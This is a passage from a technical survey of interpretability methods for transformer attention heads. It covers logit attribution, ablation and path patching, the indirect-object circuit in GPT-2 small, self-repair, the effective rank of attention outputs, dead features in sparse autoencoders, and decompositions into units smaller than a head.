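Llama recovers its sink by the third layer, but Mistral loses it and predicts slightly better. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral's training with a sliding window, in which later tokens can't attend to the start of a long text. The test used texts of at most 64 tokens, where over-mixing should matter least. The gated models of Qiu and colleagues are stronger evidence, because they lost most of their attention on the first token and still improved. Heads seem to need a way to write nothing, and the sink is one such way.

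A sink's write may also carry some information. Mudarisov and colleagues found that sink values point slightly away from the other values, with median cosines of about −0.1 to −0.2. They also grouped heads by the source that most often makes the largest contribution, and in some models the largest group was the one dominated by the sink. A short value vector can still make the largest single contribution if the remaining attention is spread over many tokens. For models that process images and text, *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work arguing that the sink encodes global information that affects the output.

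### Direct logit attribution

A long write doesn't necessarily change the prediction. Direct logit attribution measures how much a head's write raises the logit of a chosen token t without passing through any later layer. Ferrando and colleagues give the formula for each source separately. With the final normalisation included, it is

(1/σ) · w_t · A_ij W_OV x_j

where w_t is the token's row of W_U and σ is the number by which the final normalisation divides the stream. Adding up the sources gives the head's total. To exclude shifts that all logits share, one usually compares two tokens or subtracts the average logit.

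In the example, suppose the rows for two candidate tokens differ by a vector of length 3, and σ is 1.5. If the write of length 0.09 has the same direction as this difference and the write of length 0.5 is perpendicular to it, the first adds 3 × 0.09 / 1.5 = 0.18 to the gap between the two logits and the second adds nothing.

The formula takes σ from the actual run and treats it as a constant, although σ depends on everything in the stream, including the head's own write. All heads at the same position share one σ, so leaving it out doesn't affect their ranking there, but it can distort comparisons between texts. More importantly, the measure misses writes that only later layers use. For example, a duplicate-token head can matter a great deal to the task with names but have almost no direct effect on the logits.

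### Ablation and path patching

Ablation replaces a head's output and reruns the rest of the model, so the change in the prediction includes effects through later layers. The replacement can be zero, the head's average output over a set of texts (mean ablation), or its output on another text (resample ablation).

Setting a head's output to zero removes more than replacing it with an average. Suppose a head writes 5 along some direction on every text, plus or minus 0.2 depending on which name it attends to. Later layers may rely on the constant 5 as if it were a bias. Zeroing the output removes this constant too, while averaging removes only the 0.2 that depends on the name. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in GPT-2 small and used averages from prompts with the same wording but three unrelated names. Their results can therefore explain why the model predicts one name over another,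 but not why it predicts a name at all.

Path patching asks how much of the effect travels along a particular route. It takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the original prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run a prompt with different names and save the output of the head under study.
3. Run the original prompt again, substituting the output from step 2 only along the chosen route, while the other heads on the way keep their saved outputs.

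The route can end at the logits or at a later head's queries, keys or values. Wang and colleagues also let it pass through MLPs, which recompute their outputs. The "direct" effect on the logits in their version therefore includes effects through the MLPs, which direct logit attribution leaves out.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

Researchers have used these measures most on the task with names, which is called indirect object identification. The correct answer is the name that the prompt doesn't repeat. On 100,000 prompts built from 15 templates, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average gap of 3.56. The correct name's average probability was only 49%, because other words can follow too. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%, but it may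 measure success differently from Wang and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the logits, first patching each head's path to the logits at the last position. Replacing the outputs of the name movers (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) greatly reduced the gap between the names' logits, while replacing those of the negative heads (L10H7 and L11H10) increased it.

They then measured what the name movers write by taking, for each prompt, the dot product of a head's output with each name's row of W_U, leaving out the final normalisation. Across 500 prompts, this dot product correlated with the head's attention to that name at more than 0.81. Different approximations of the normalisation gave similar results. On its own, the correlation is limited evidence of copying, since what a head writes from a source grows with its attention to that source. The copy scores above 95% are better evidence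 because they come from names in general.

Patching the routes into the name movers' queries led to four inhibition heads, and further steps led to the heads that detect the repeated name. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes: name movers, negative heads, inhibition heads, duplicate-token heads, induction heads, previous-token heads and backup name movers. The induction heads also signal the repetition, with the help of the previous-token heads. The backup name movers take over some of the copying if researchers remove the name movers.

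Wang and colleagues acknowledged gaps in this account. The circuit failed the hardest of their tests. It also leaves every MLP in place, and when they removed all the MLPs after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The circuit is an average over prompts, so it may hide the differences between name orders that Franco and colleagues later found.

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* tests whether the task needs such a complicated circuit. It trained one-layer models without MLPs or normalisation on sequences containing two of six names, one of them repeated. A model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 0.5, while a model with two heads always predicted the correct name.

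Projecting each head's output onto the name directions showed how the two heads together favour the correct name. One head raises the logits of both names, and the other mostly raises the correct name's logit and lowers the wrong one's. In an idealised case, the first head adds (1, 1) to the logits of the correct and wrong names and the second adds (1, −1), for a total of (2, 0). In practice, the second head doesn't raise one logit by exactly as much as it lowers the other. Each head's output is ambiguous or incomplete alone, so measuring one head at a time would miss how they solve the task together.

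The paper suggests that GPT-2's circuit may be more complicated than the task requires because GPT-2 must do many other things. That is plausible, but the result doesn't show that Wang and colleagues described GPT-2 incorrectly. The small model's inputs always have the names in the same positions, and its accuracy fell to about 70% when it was trained without position information. Every training batch also contained all 60 possible sequences, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that the circuit would work on anything new.

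### Self-repair

Backup name movers are one example of self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for a component that researchers have removed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define its size as

self-repair = (change in the correct token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit, replacing its output with an unrelated one changes that direct effect by about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Ablation then gives an estimate of the head's importance that is less than half the estimate from direct logit attribution.

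They measured this on a million tokens of ordinary text in Pythia-1B and on similar or smaller samples in other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, though on average it didn't restore the whole effect. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so the prediction improved without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, such as L20H14 in Pythia-410M, there was no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit. Multiplying ablation scores by a fixed factor therefore can't correct for self-repair.

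Part of the repair, possibly 30%, comes from the final normalisation. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If S is the divisor before the removal and S′ the divisor after it, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

If the logit is 15, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the direct effect changes by −0.5, the result is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale therefore hides more than half of the head's effect.

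The same change would barely affect the gap to a close competitor. If another token has a logit of 14 and the head doesn't affect it directly, the gap falls from 1 to 0.51, compared with 0.50 without rescaling. Measuring gaps between logits therefore avoids much of this kind of self-repair when the competing logits are close. Zero ablation is especially prone to this self-repair. In Pythia-160M, setting a last-layer head's output to zero could raise the correct token's logit even when the head's direct effect was positive.

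The rest comes from components that respond to what the head wrote. Some MLP neurons partly erase what earlier components wrote, so they erase less when the head's write is gone. Negative heads contribute through copy suppression. Backup heads start writing the answer themselves, and McDougall and colleagues found that this is a different mechanism from copy suppression. Removing several heads together may not solve the problem, as the replication in *MURANO* showed for the three name movers. A small ablation score can mean that a head does little, or that the model has other ways to get the same answer. Direct logit attribution helps tell these apart, because it measures what the head contributed before anything compensated for its absence.

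| Measure | Input needed | What it captures | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | One run on the text | Where the head looks | Ignores how much the head moves from each source |
| Attention × value length | One run | The size of each source's share in the mixed value | Changes when W_V and W_O are re-expressed |
| Attention × written length | One run and W_O | The size of what each source adds to the stream | Ignores direction, so it misses cancellation |
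| Direct logit attribution | One run, W_U and the final normalisation's divisor | The direct change in a chosen token's logit | Misses effects through later layers |
| Ablation | A second run with a replacement output | The total effect of removing the head | Self-repair can hide the effect, and the result depends on the replacement |
| Path patching | Runs on two matched prompts and one patched run per route | The effect along a chosen route | Depends on the second prompt and takes many runs to search all routes |

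## How much of the residual stream attention layers write into

A head in GPT-2 small can write into at most 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, but each layer has 12 heads, so the architecture allows a layer to write into all 768 (12 × 64). The same is true of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 heads of width 128 per layer and a stream of width 4,096. If a layer's combined output occupies fewer dimensions than the stream has, the limit on each head's rank cannot be the reason.

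Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found that attention outputs occupy fewer dimensions than MLP outputs or the residual stream. They collected 10 million vectors each from the attention layer's output, the MLP's output and the residual stream after both. They subtracted the mean vector at each site and computed the singular values, which are proportional to the standard deviation along each direction. The effective rank was about 60% of the width for attention outputs and usually around 90% for the other two sites. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the attention output's effective rank was about 2,523, and five separate samples of 10 million tokens agreed to within about one dimension.

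The middle layers of other models show how far the pattern extends:

| Model and text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, mostly English | 67% | 92% | 85% |
| Pythia-2.8B, mostly English | 65% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 58% | 87% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B, code | 59% | 85% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, mostly English | 44% | 58% | 39% |

Attention outputs have a lower effective rank than MLP outputs in every row, but in the last two rows the residual stream has the lowest effective rank of the three.

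Wang and colleagues also tested how many directions are needed at each site by keeping only the strongest ones and comparing the damage with that from setting the whole site to zero. Keeping 39.1% of the directions in the attention output avoided over 99% of the damage, while the MLP output required 95.3% and the residual stream 96.9%. The baselines differ because zeroing the residual stream erases everything the model has computed up to that layer, while zeroing one attention output leaves the rest of the stream intact. Large errors in the attention output also have little effect on the loss. A sparse autoencoder that missed about a third of the attention output's variance raised the loss by only 0.008.

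### What the 60% depends on

Sixty percent of 4,096 is still about 2,450 dimensions, or 19 times the width of one head, so "collapse" is a strong word for it. The number also depends on the measure. Suppose the singular values fall exponentially across 4,096 directions, with the last at 1.5% of the first:

| Measure | Directions | Share of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 2,450 | 60% |
| Energy threshold at 99% | 2,240 | 55% |
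| Energy threshold at 90% | 1,120 | 27% |
| Participation ratio | 975 | 24% |
| Stable rank | 490 | 12% |

Centring the outputs, or subtracting their mean, also affects some measures far more than others. If outputs vary equally in all 4,096 directions around a mean vector as long as their typical deviation from it, skipping centring lowers the effective rank only to about 3,900 but lowers the stable rank from 4,096 to 2. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) calls attention outputs low-dimensional because of low stable ranks in models such as LLaMA 70B. It measured queries, keys and values rather than the layer's output, and its formula does not subtract the mean, so its results are not a second measurement of the same effect.

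If the heads' mixed values varied equally in all directions and W_O were a square matrix of independent random numbers, the attention layer's output would have an effective rank of about 80% of the width, because such matrices have uneven singular values. This makes 100% the wrong baseline. An MLP's output matrix has more columns than rows (3.5 times as many in Llama-3.1-8B), and a random matrix of that shape would give about 96%. The shapes of the matrices could therefore account for roughly half of the 30-point gap between attention and MLP outputs.

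A low effective rank over a whole corpus also doesn't mean that attention makes the stream less varied within a text. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) centred the stream across the tokens of a single prompt and computed its effective rank from variances (squared singular values) before and after each sublayer in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At the layer where the effective rank was lowest, attention raised it by about 5% on average, and the MLP lowered it by about 7%.

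### Head outputs or the output matrix

To find where the uneven spectrum comes from, Wang and colleagues split the variance in each direction into two factors. Let z be the mixed values of all heads stacked into one vector, so that the layer writes W_O z. Along a direction e of length 1, the variance of the write is

Var(e · W_O z) = ‖v‖² · Var(v̂ · z), where v = W_Oᵀ e and v̂ = v / ‖v‖

The first factor is how strongly W_O writes along e, and the second is how much the head outputs vary along the direction that W_O maps to e. In Llama-3.1-8B, the head outputs largely determined the shape of the spectrum in the strongest directions, while W_O accounted for most of the drop among the weakest. Wang and colleagues conclude that W_O compresses the head outputs further.

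But the split depends on how a model divides each head's W_OV between W_V and W_O. Suppose two heads of width 1 have independent values with standard deviation 1, and W_O writes the first at strength 1 and the second, in a perpendicular direction, at strength 0.2. The whole difference then appears to come from W_O. If we multiply the second head's W_V by 0.2 and its column of W_O by 5, the layer writes the same vectors, but the whole difference now appears to come from the head outputs. Weight decay removes much of this freedom. If a head's two matrices are balanced, only rotations remain, and they leave the split unchanged. The split is a fair description of a balanced model's matrices, but it can't show that W_O causes the low effective rank.

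Overlap between the heads' write subspaces does not depend on that choice, and Wang and colleagues suggest it as the explanation. Suppose one head writes along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8), with independent values of standard deviation 1. Together they reach both dimensions, but their combined output has a standard deviation of 1.26 along (2, 1)/√5 and only 0.63 along the perpendicular direction, so its effective rank is 1.89 instead of 2.

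Individual heads seem to use nearly all of their available dimensions. Wang and colleagues found that the active subspace of a head's output has close to d_head dimensions. This fits the view that a layer's effective rank is low because its heads overlap better than the view that each head writes to fewer dimensions. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) makes the same argument from theory, although its claim that specialised heads tend to align is a conjecture. In the small model of Bushnaq and colleagues, write subspaces in one layer overlapped at most slightly more than chance. Correlated head outputs would also lower the effective rank, even if the write subspaces were perpendicular. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) leaves the effect of such alignment on a layer's effective dimension to future work.

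### The spectrum of W_O

Studies of the weights alone find too little concentration to call it a collapse. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) tracked W_O while a 12-layer model trained for 30,000 steps. The number of singular values needed to capture 99% of the energy fell from about 590 to between 550 and 575.

Concentration seems to be greatest near the end of a model. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (Garbers and Oh, 2026) compared eleven GPT-2-style models trained on different languages and texts. The effective rank of W_O dropped in the last few layers, while its Frobenius norm rose almost linearly with depth. Late layers therefore have larger output matrices that are concentrated in fewer directions. Garbers and Oh then initialised new models with similar norms and spectra, but this brought no overall benefit. Validation perplexity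 was 21.68 with standard initialisation and between 21.93 and 22.24 with their three versions, based on one run each. The specific directions in which a matrix is concentrated probably matter more than how uneven its spectrum is.

Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) tried to separate learned directions from noise in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*. They estimated the noise level from the median squared singular value and counted the singular values above the range expected from a random matrix. In LLaMA-2-7B, W_O had an average of 1,393 such outliers per layer (34% of its singular values), and these held 79% of the energy.

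These figures are close to what a random matrix would give. With the usual formula for the edge of the random range, the noise estimate behind them puts the cutoff for a square matrix at twice the median squared singular value. In a random square matrix, about 31% of the squared singular values exceed that cutoff, and they hold about 72% of the energy. The "outliers" are therefore better understood as the strongest third of the spectrum.

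That third is certainly important. When Dewage and colleagues removed it from the query, key, value and output matrices of Mistral-7B together, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, fell from 81.4% to 25.6%, about the level of guessing. Removing equally many weaker directions did much less damage in LLaMA-2-7B, where accuracy fell from 76.0% to 71.0%. But the weaker directions hold much less of the energy, so the comparison doesn't show that they matter less per unit of energy. They tested only the weaker directions when removing directions from W_O alone. Removing 47,676 of these across LLaMA-3-8B lowered HellaSwag accuracy from 82.1% to 78.9% and accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge, from 66.0% to 60.6%.

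They also found that W_O writes unusually strongly to certain single coordinates of the stream in layer after layer. In LLaMA-2-7B, coordinate 1512 stood out in all 32 layers. Rotating the stream would leave the model's behavior unchanged, but training evidently doesn't affect all axes equally.

### Dead features in sparse autoencoders

The low effective rank causes many features to die when sparse autoencoders are trained on attention outputs. A dead feature here is one that never activates over 10 million tokens. In the autoencoders that Wang and colleagues studied, each feature computes a score from its dot product with the input, and only the k features with the highest scores activate. A feature that points mostly in directions where the outputs barely vary tends to score too low to activate. It then receives no gradient, so it can't turn toward a more useful direction.

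Wang and colleagues found far more dead features at attention outputs than in the residual stream. In layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 features and k = 64, 75.7% of features were dead at the attention output, compared with 0.06% in the residual stream. Effective rank does not explain all the variation in dead features. Layer 23's attention output has a higher effective rank than layer 15's (2,654 versus 2,506) but slightly more dead features (56.7% versus 54.7%).

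Their remedy, active subspace initialisation, changes only the starting point:

1. Centre a sample of activations and find its strongest singular directions (they used 768 of 4,096).
2. Draw random feature directions and project them onto the subspace that these span.
3. Use the same directions for the encoder, which computes the scores, and train as usual.

The table shows results for layer 15 with 32,768 features and k = 50. The auxiliary loss is an existing remedy that trains dead features to reconstruct what the others miss.

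| Method | Dead features | Normalised error | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16,144 | 0.334 | 0.0084 |
| Auxiliary loss | 55 | 0.322 | 0.0080 |
| Active subspace initialisation | 4 | 0.317 | 0.0078 |

Reviving almost half the dictionary reduced the error by only about 5%. Starting in a random subspace made the results worse, so the choice of subspace matters. The method helped little in the residual stream or when training began with many active features and gradually reduced their number.

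With one million features, the share of dead ones fell from 87% to below 1%, but only when Wang and colleagues also switched the optimiser to SparseAdam, which updates a feature's momentum only when that feature receives a gradient. Without SparseAdam, the initialisation left more dead features than the auxiliary loss did at the largest sizes, though it still gave a lower error.

Wang and colleagues call low rank a key cause of dead features, but they also acknowledge that the causal mechanism is unresolved. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a different cause in the residual streams of language, vision and biological models. If the activations have mean μ, a feature w has the score

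w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

When μ is large compared with the variation around it, the first term determines whether a feature activates, so features that point away from μ never do. Subtracting the mean removed nearly all dead features at initialisation in every model's representative layer except that of Evo1, a genomic model in which 4 of 4,096 directions held 99% of the variance. Low rank caused the dead features in Evo1, but it was far more extreme there than in attention outputs.

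Active subspace initialisation might work partly by removing the same offset. A coordinate with a large mean but little variation would not be among the strongest directions of centred data, so projecting the features onto those directions would also remove most of their dot product with μ. A random subspace would not remove it selectively, so the random-subspace control can't distinguish the effect of the mean from that of low effective rank. Training autoencoders on centred attention outputs with ordinary initialisation would help separate them. If most of the dead features disappeared, the mean would be the main cause, and if they remained, low effective rank would be the likelier one.

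## Units smaller than a head, or spread over several

The autoencoders in the previous section treat an attention layer's output as one vector, regardless of which head wrote each part. Most of the other methods described so far analyze individual heads. But the division into heads comes from the architecture, and training doesn't reward a model for giving each head exactly one function.

Many heads have several roles. Gould and colleagues' successor head, for example, also completes acronyms. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small for multiple roles. They trained an SAE on each attention layer, picked the ten features most specific to each head, and read the texts that activate them. They estimate that at least 90% of the heads have multiple unrelated roles. The estimate depends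 on human judgement about which features are related, because counting features is not enough. A head that only did induction would also have many features, perhaps one for predicting "board" and another for predicting "you".

### Attention superposition

Several heads can also share a task. A single head cannot complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" correctly, because its OV circuit receives only the source token "keep". A model could give each phrase its own head, but *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* points out that this fails when there are more such phrases than heads. The model may then spread the phrases over several heads. Suppose two heads must complete these two phrases and "keep … on track". At full attention, head 1 adds 4 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to that of "bay", and head 2 adds 3 to "bay" and 4 to "track". Attention from head 1 alone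 favors "mind", attention from head 2 alone favors "track", and full attention from both favors "bay", which gets 6 while the others get 4.

| Present token | Attention to "keep" (head 1, head 2) | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" | Added to "track" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.8, 0 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0 |
| at | 0.6, 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| on | 0, 0.8 | 0 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

The right word gets the largest boost in every row, although no head is dedicated to "keep at bay". Head 1 on its own completes two phrases and often promotes the wrong word. This is attention superposition, where a layer implements more functions than it has heads by spreading the functions across them.

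A toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) shows that training can produce such arrangements. The target output comes from five "true" heads with random attention patterns A^k and random matrices W_OV^k, followed by a step that sets negative numbers to zero. The trained model has only two heads. It learns two numbers for each true head, which form a vector m_k, and uses them to mix both the patterns and the OV matrices. Multiplying out, its two heads together write

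Σ_k Σ_l (m_k · m_l) A^k ⊗ W_OV^l

This would match the five true heads exactly if the vectors m_k were perpendicular and had length 1, but at most two vectors in a plane can be mutually perpendicular. If the five were evenly spaced around a circle, their dot products would be 0.31 or −0.81, so each attention pattern would also move some of what the other heads should move. This interference matters less when the patterns and matrices are mostly zeros. Anthropic found superposition when the OV matrices were sparse, but usually not when they were dense. The toy model receives the true attention patterns as input, so it does not test whether a real QK circuit could form the mixtures.

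The following year, in *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for the same effect in an 18-layer language model. They trained a replacement layer with 100,000 features to reproduce the output of an attention layer. Each feature reads one direction at the source and writes one direction at the destination, using its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The restricted features also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated.

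They describe this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. Some of the advantage may come from the greater flexibility of a feature that can combine patterns, since it can subtract one head's pattern from another's. Units may also extend beyond one layer. An autoencoder trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders.

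### Sparse autoencoders on stacked values

Kissane and colleagues train their autoencoders on the mixed values of all the heads in a layer, stacked into one vector z, before W_O acts on them. The autoencoder approximates this vector as

z ≈ b + Σ_i f_i d_i

where b is a constant vector, d_i is the direction of feature i, and f_i is its activation, which is never negative and usually zero. Because z is a stack, each d_i divides into one slice per head. The length of a slice, as a share of the total length of all the slices, estimates how much of the feature comes from that head.

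Suppose a feature's slices for two heads have lengths 0.6 and 0.8, so the heads' shares are 43% and 57%. If we double the first head's W_V and halve its W_O, the layer's output stays the same, but the slices of an equivalent feature have lengths in the ratio 1.2 to 0.8, and the shares become 60% and 40%. Multiplying each slice by its head's W_O before measuring its length would make the shares independent of this rescaling. Weight decay also reduces the problem, because the rotations it still allows don't change the slice lengths.

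A second attribution is computed on a particular text. Apart from constants, a feature's activation before the autoencoder's nonlinear step is a dot product between z and a learned vector, so it splits into a sum over heads. If the attention weights are held fixed, it also splits into a sum over source positions. For a feature that predicts "board" by induction, the split over positions shows which earlier "board" the information came from.

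The autoencoders work well on GPT-2 small but less well on the larger Gemma-2B. Zeroing the attention layer increases the model's loss, and "loss recovered" is the share of that increase avoided by using the reconstruction instead.

| Model and layer | Average active features | Loss recovered | Interpretable features (of 30 inspected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% |
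| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% |
| Gemma-2B, layer 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% |

The features also helped explain why models have so many induction heads. In GPT-2 small, some of these heads respond mainly when a long stretch of text repeats, while others respond to short repetitions.

Jermyn and colleagues also trained autoencoders on attention outputs and found interpretable features. But they note that the heads that contribute to a feature can vary from prompt to prompt, and that the features don't explain why the heads attended where they did.

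### Low-rank sparse attention

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace each attention layer with thousands of much smaller heads. Each small head, or unit, has an OV matrix of rank 1. It reads one direction w_v and writes one direction w_o, so its whole output at position i is a single number times w_o:

z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w_v · x_j)

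At each position, only the K units with the largest z_i write anything. Training minimises the squared difference between the units' combined output and the original layer's output.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads per original layer | 12 | 32 |
| Units per replacement layer | about 6,000 | about 33,000 |
| Separate attention patterns | 96 | 256 |
| Units active per position | 64 | 128 |
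| Parameters per layer, original and replacement | 2.25 million, 18 million | 64 million, 512 million |

The units share attention patterns because He and colleagues found that narrower QK circuits performed much worse, and giving every unit its own full-width circuit would take too many parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, 128 units share each pattern, so a group is almost an ordinary head of width 128, except that selection happens between the values and the output. Selection acts on individual coordinates, so rotating a group's values would change what it writes. This gives the coordinates a meaning they don't have in an ordinary head. The gates of Qiu and colleagues do the same.

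About a quarter of the units correspond to several original heads. One unit in Pythia-160M continues repeated text only when the next token is "you", and is split almost equally between two induction heads in layer 5. Three of the arithmetic units in Llama-3.1-8B carry the first number in "36+62=" to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

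In automated scoring, the units were about as interpretable as SAE features of the same layers in Pythia-160M. They scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons, lower in 3 and tied in 15. Unlike an SAE feature, each unit has one attention pattern, so researchers can trace why it attended to a token. But the units learn their own query and key matrices, so a close match to the layer's output doesn't prove that the layer attends to tokens in the same way.

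Rank 1 may also be too narrow for some functions. A skip-trigram needs to move only one direction, but induction must copy many different tokens, so it breaks up into separate units such as the one for "you". When Jermyn and colleagues grouped features by the heads that move them, the group sizes formed a smooth range rather than the many small groups and few large ones they expected. They saw no sign that OV circuits tend toward particular dimensions.

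They had earlier tried a replacement layer that lets the rank vary. Its penalty for each head is the product of the nuclear norms of W_QK and W_OV, raised to a power β between 1/2 and 1. If β = 0.75 and all nonzero singular values are 1, a head that handles ten unrelated skip-trigrams has nuclear norms of 10 and 10, so its penalty is 100^0.75, or about 32. Ten separate heads of rank 1 have a total penalty of only 10, so the penalty favours splitting them. An induction head with rank 10 in both matrices also has a penalty of about 32. Dividing its copying among ten heads would raise the total to 10 × 10^0.75, or about 56, because every head would still need the full QK matrix, so the penalty favours keeping it whole. They could not resolve the difficulties in training this layer, which learned some heads for skip-trigrams and for induction but gave messy results.

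### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition divides the model's own matrices instead of training a substitute for the layer. Bushnaq and colleagues, from the AI company Goodfire and elsewhere, applied it to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, a d_model of 768 and six heads of width 128 per layer. They write each weight matrix as a sum of outer products,

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

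where Δ is a small remainder. Each piece reads one direction and writes one, like a channel of the SVD, but the pieces do not have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the rank of the matrix. The method starts with 1,024 pieces for each layer's W_V and as many for its W_O, although both matrices have rank at most 768. These matrices stack all six heads, so a single piece of W_V can feed the values of every head.

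Many different sums give the same matrix. The method looks for one in which the model needs only a few pieces at any position. Consider the interference-free matrix from the section on singular directions:

```
| 1  -0.75 |     | 1  -0.75 |     | 0  0    |
| 0   1.25 |  =  | 0   0    |  +  | 0  1.25 |
```

If the source is (1, 0), the second piece reads 0 and can be removed without effect. If the source is (0.6, 0.8), the first piece reads 0 and can be removed instead. Both SVD channels would be necessary for either source, so a search for a decomposition in which each source needs few pieces favours the stored pairs.

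During training, a second network estimates each piece's causal importance at each position as a number g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by a mask with any value from g to 1. A piece with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 may be removed entirely, partly or not at all. Training pushes the model's output probabilities to stay nearly the same whichever mask values are chosen, and a penalty keeps the importance values low.

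Removing all the unimportant pieces at once is too weak a test. A decomposition could include an arbitrary matrix P as one piece and −P as another. Removing both changes nothing, so neither seems to matter, but removing only P leaves −P behind and can change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore train with both random masks and adversarial masks, which gradient ascent adjusts to do as much damage as possible. This also discourages a decomposition that uses a new piece for every training text.

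The full model has 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 are in use and about 205 are needed at an average position. In layer 1, only 226 value pieces and 97 output pieces are in use, so that layer does not need more pieces than the rank. Some pieces have obvious roles. One value piece responds to "and", "or" and "but", and another responds to words for positions in time, such as "December".

Keeping only the pieces with nonzero importance raises the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had already reached after about 12% of its training. The adversarial test gives a more worrying result:

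| Steps the adversary takes | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A persistent adversary can therefore wreck the output by removing only pieces that the method labels unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they argue that complete robustness is not the right goal, because an adversary can combine tiny effects from many irrelevant pieces.

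The pieces also vary between training runs. Matching each piece with its closest counterpart from another run gave an average cosine similarity of 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. The method finds some consistent structure, but the agreement is too weak to treat a particular piece as the model's true unit.

### Previous-token attention across heads

Attention to the previous token is the clearest example of a function that spans heads. In layer 1, head 1 does this most strongly, but other heads do it too. One query piece and one key piece are needed at nearly every token (96.7% and 99.8%), and they raise attention scores most at short distances. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece had almost no such effect.

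This shows that the heads share a mechanism for choosing where to attend. To find out whether they also move the same information, Bushnaq and colleagues compared their value-output matrices. For each head they form W_OVᵀ W_OV, which describes what the head reads, and W_OV W_OVᵀ, which describes what it writes. The similarity of two such matrices P and Q is

tr(PQ) / (‖P‖ ‖Q‖)

which is 0 if the heads' subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if P and Q are proportional. It depends only on W_OV, so re-expressing a head's values cannot change it. For two random heads in this model, the expected similarity is about d_head / (d_model + d_head + 1), or 0.14.

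The plain measure counts all directions equally, even those in which the stream hardly varies. A weighted version first stretches the input side of W_OV along each direction in proportion to how much the actual source vectors vary there. For example, two rank-1 heads that read (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a read similarity of 0.6², or 0.36. If the sources vary three times as much along the first axis as along the second, the weighted read directions are (3, 0) and (1.8, 0.8), and the similarity rises to 0.84. Weighting also makes unrelated heads look more similar, so the right baseline is a pair of random matrices with the same weighting.

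Compared with that baseline, the heads' read subspaces overlapped about as much as chance or slightly less, and their write subspaces about as much or slightly more. Bushnaq and colleagues call these effects "very weak" but take them as a hint that the heads carry different information about the previous token, which would let the layer move more information than one head could. The result is evidence against the heads being copies of one another, but we would also expect overlap near chance if training had put no pressure on it either way.

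They repeated the comparison for attention to punctuation, line breaks and similar boundaries, where the key piece is needed at only 16% of tokens. The heads again did not read from very similar subspaces, but the subspaces they wrote to were somewhat more similar than those of random matrices.

### Faithfulness, cost and scale

The three methods differ most in what they have to reproduce.

| | Autoencoder on attention outputs | Low-rank sparse attention | Parameter decomposition |
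|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | A direction in the layer's values or output | A rank-1 OV matrix with a shared attention pattern | A rank-1 piece of one weight matrix |
| What training must match | The activations it receives | The layer's output | The whole model's output, with pieces removed |
| Covers the choice of source | No | Yes, with newly learned weights | Yes, with pieces of the model's own weights |
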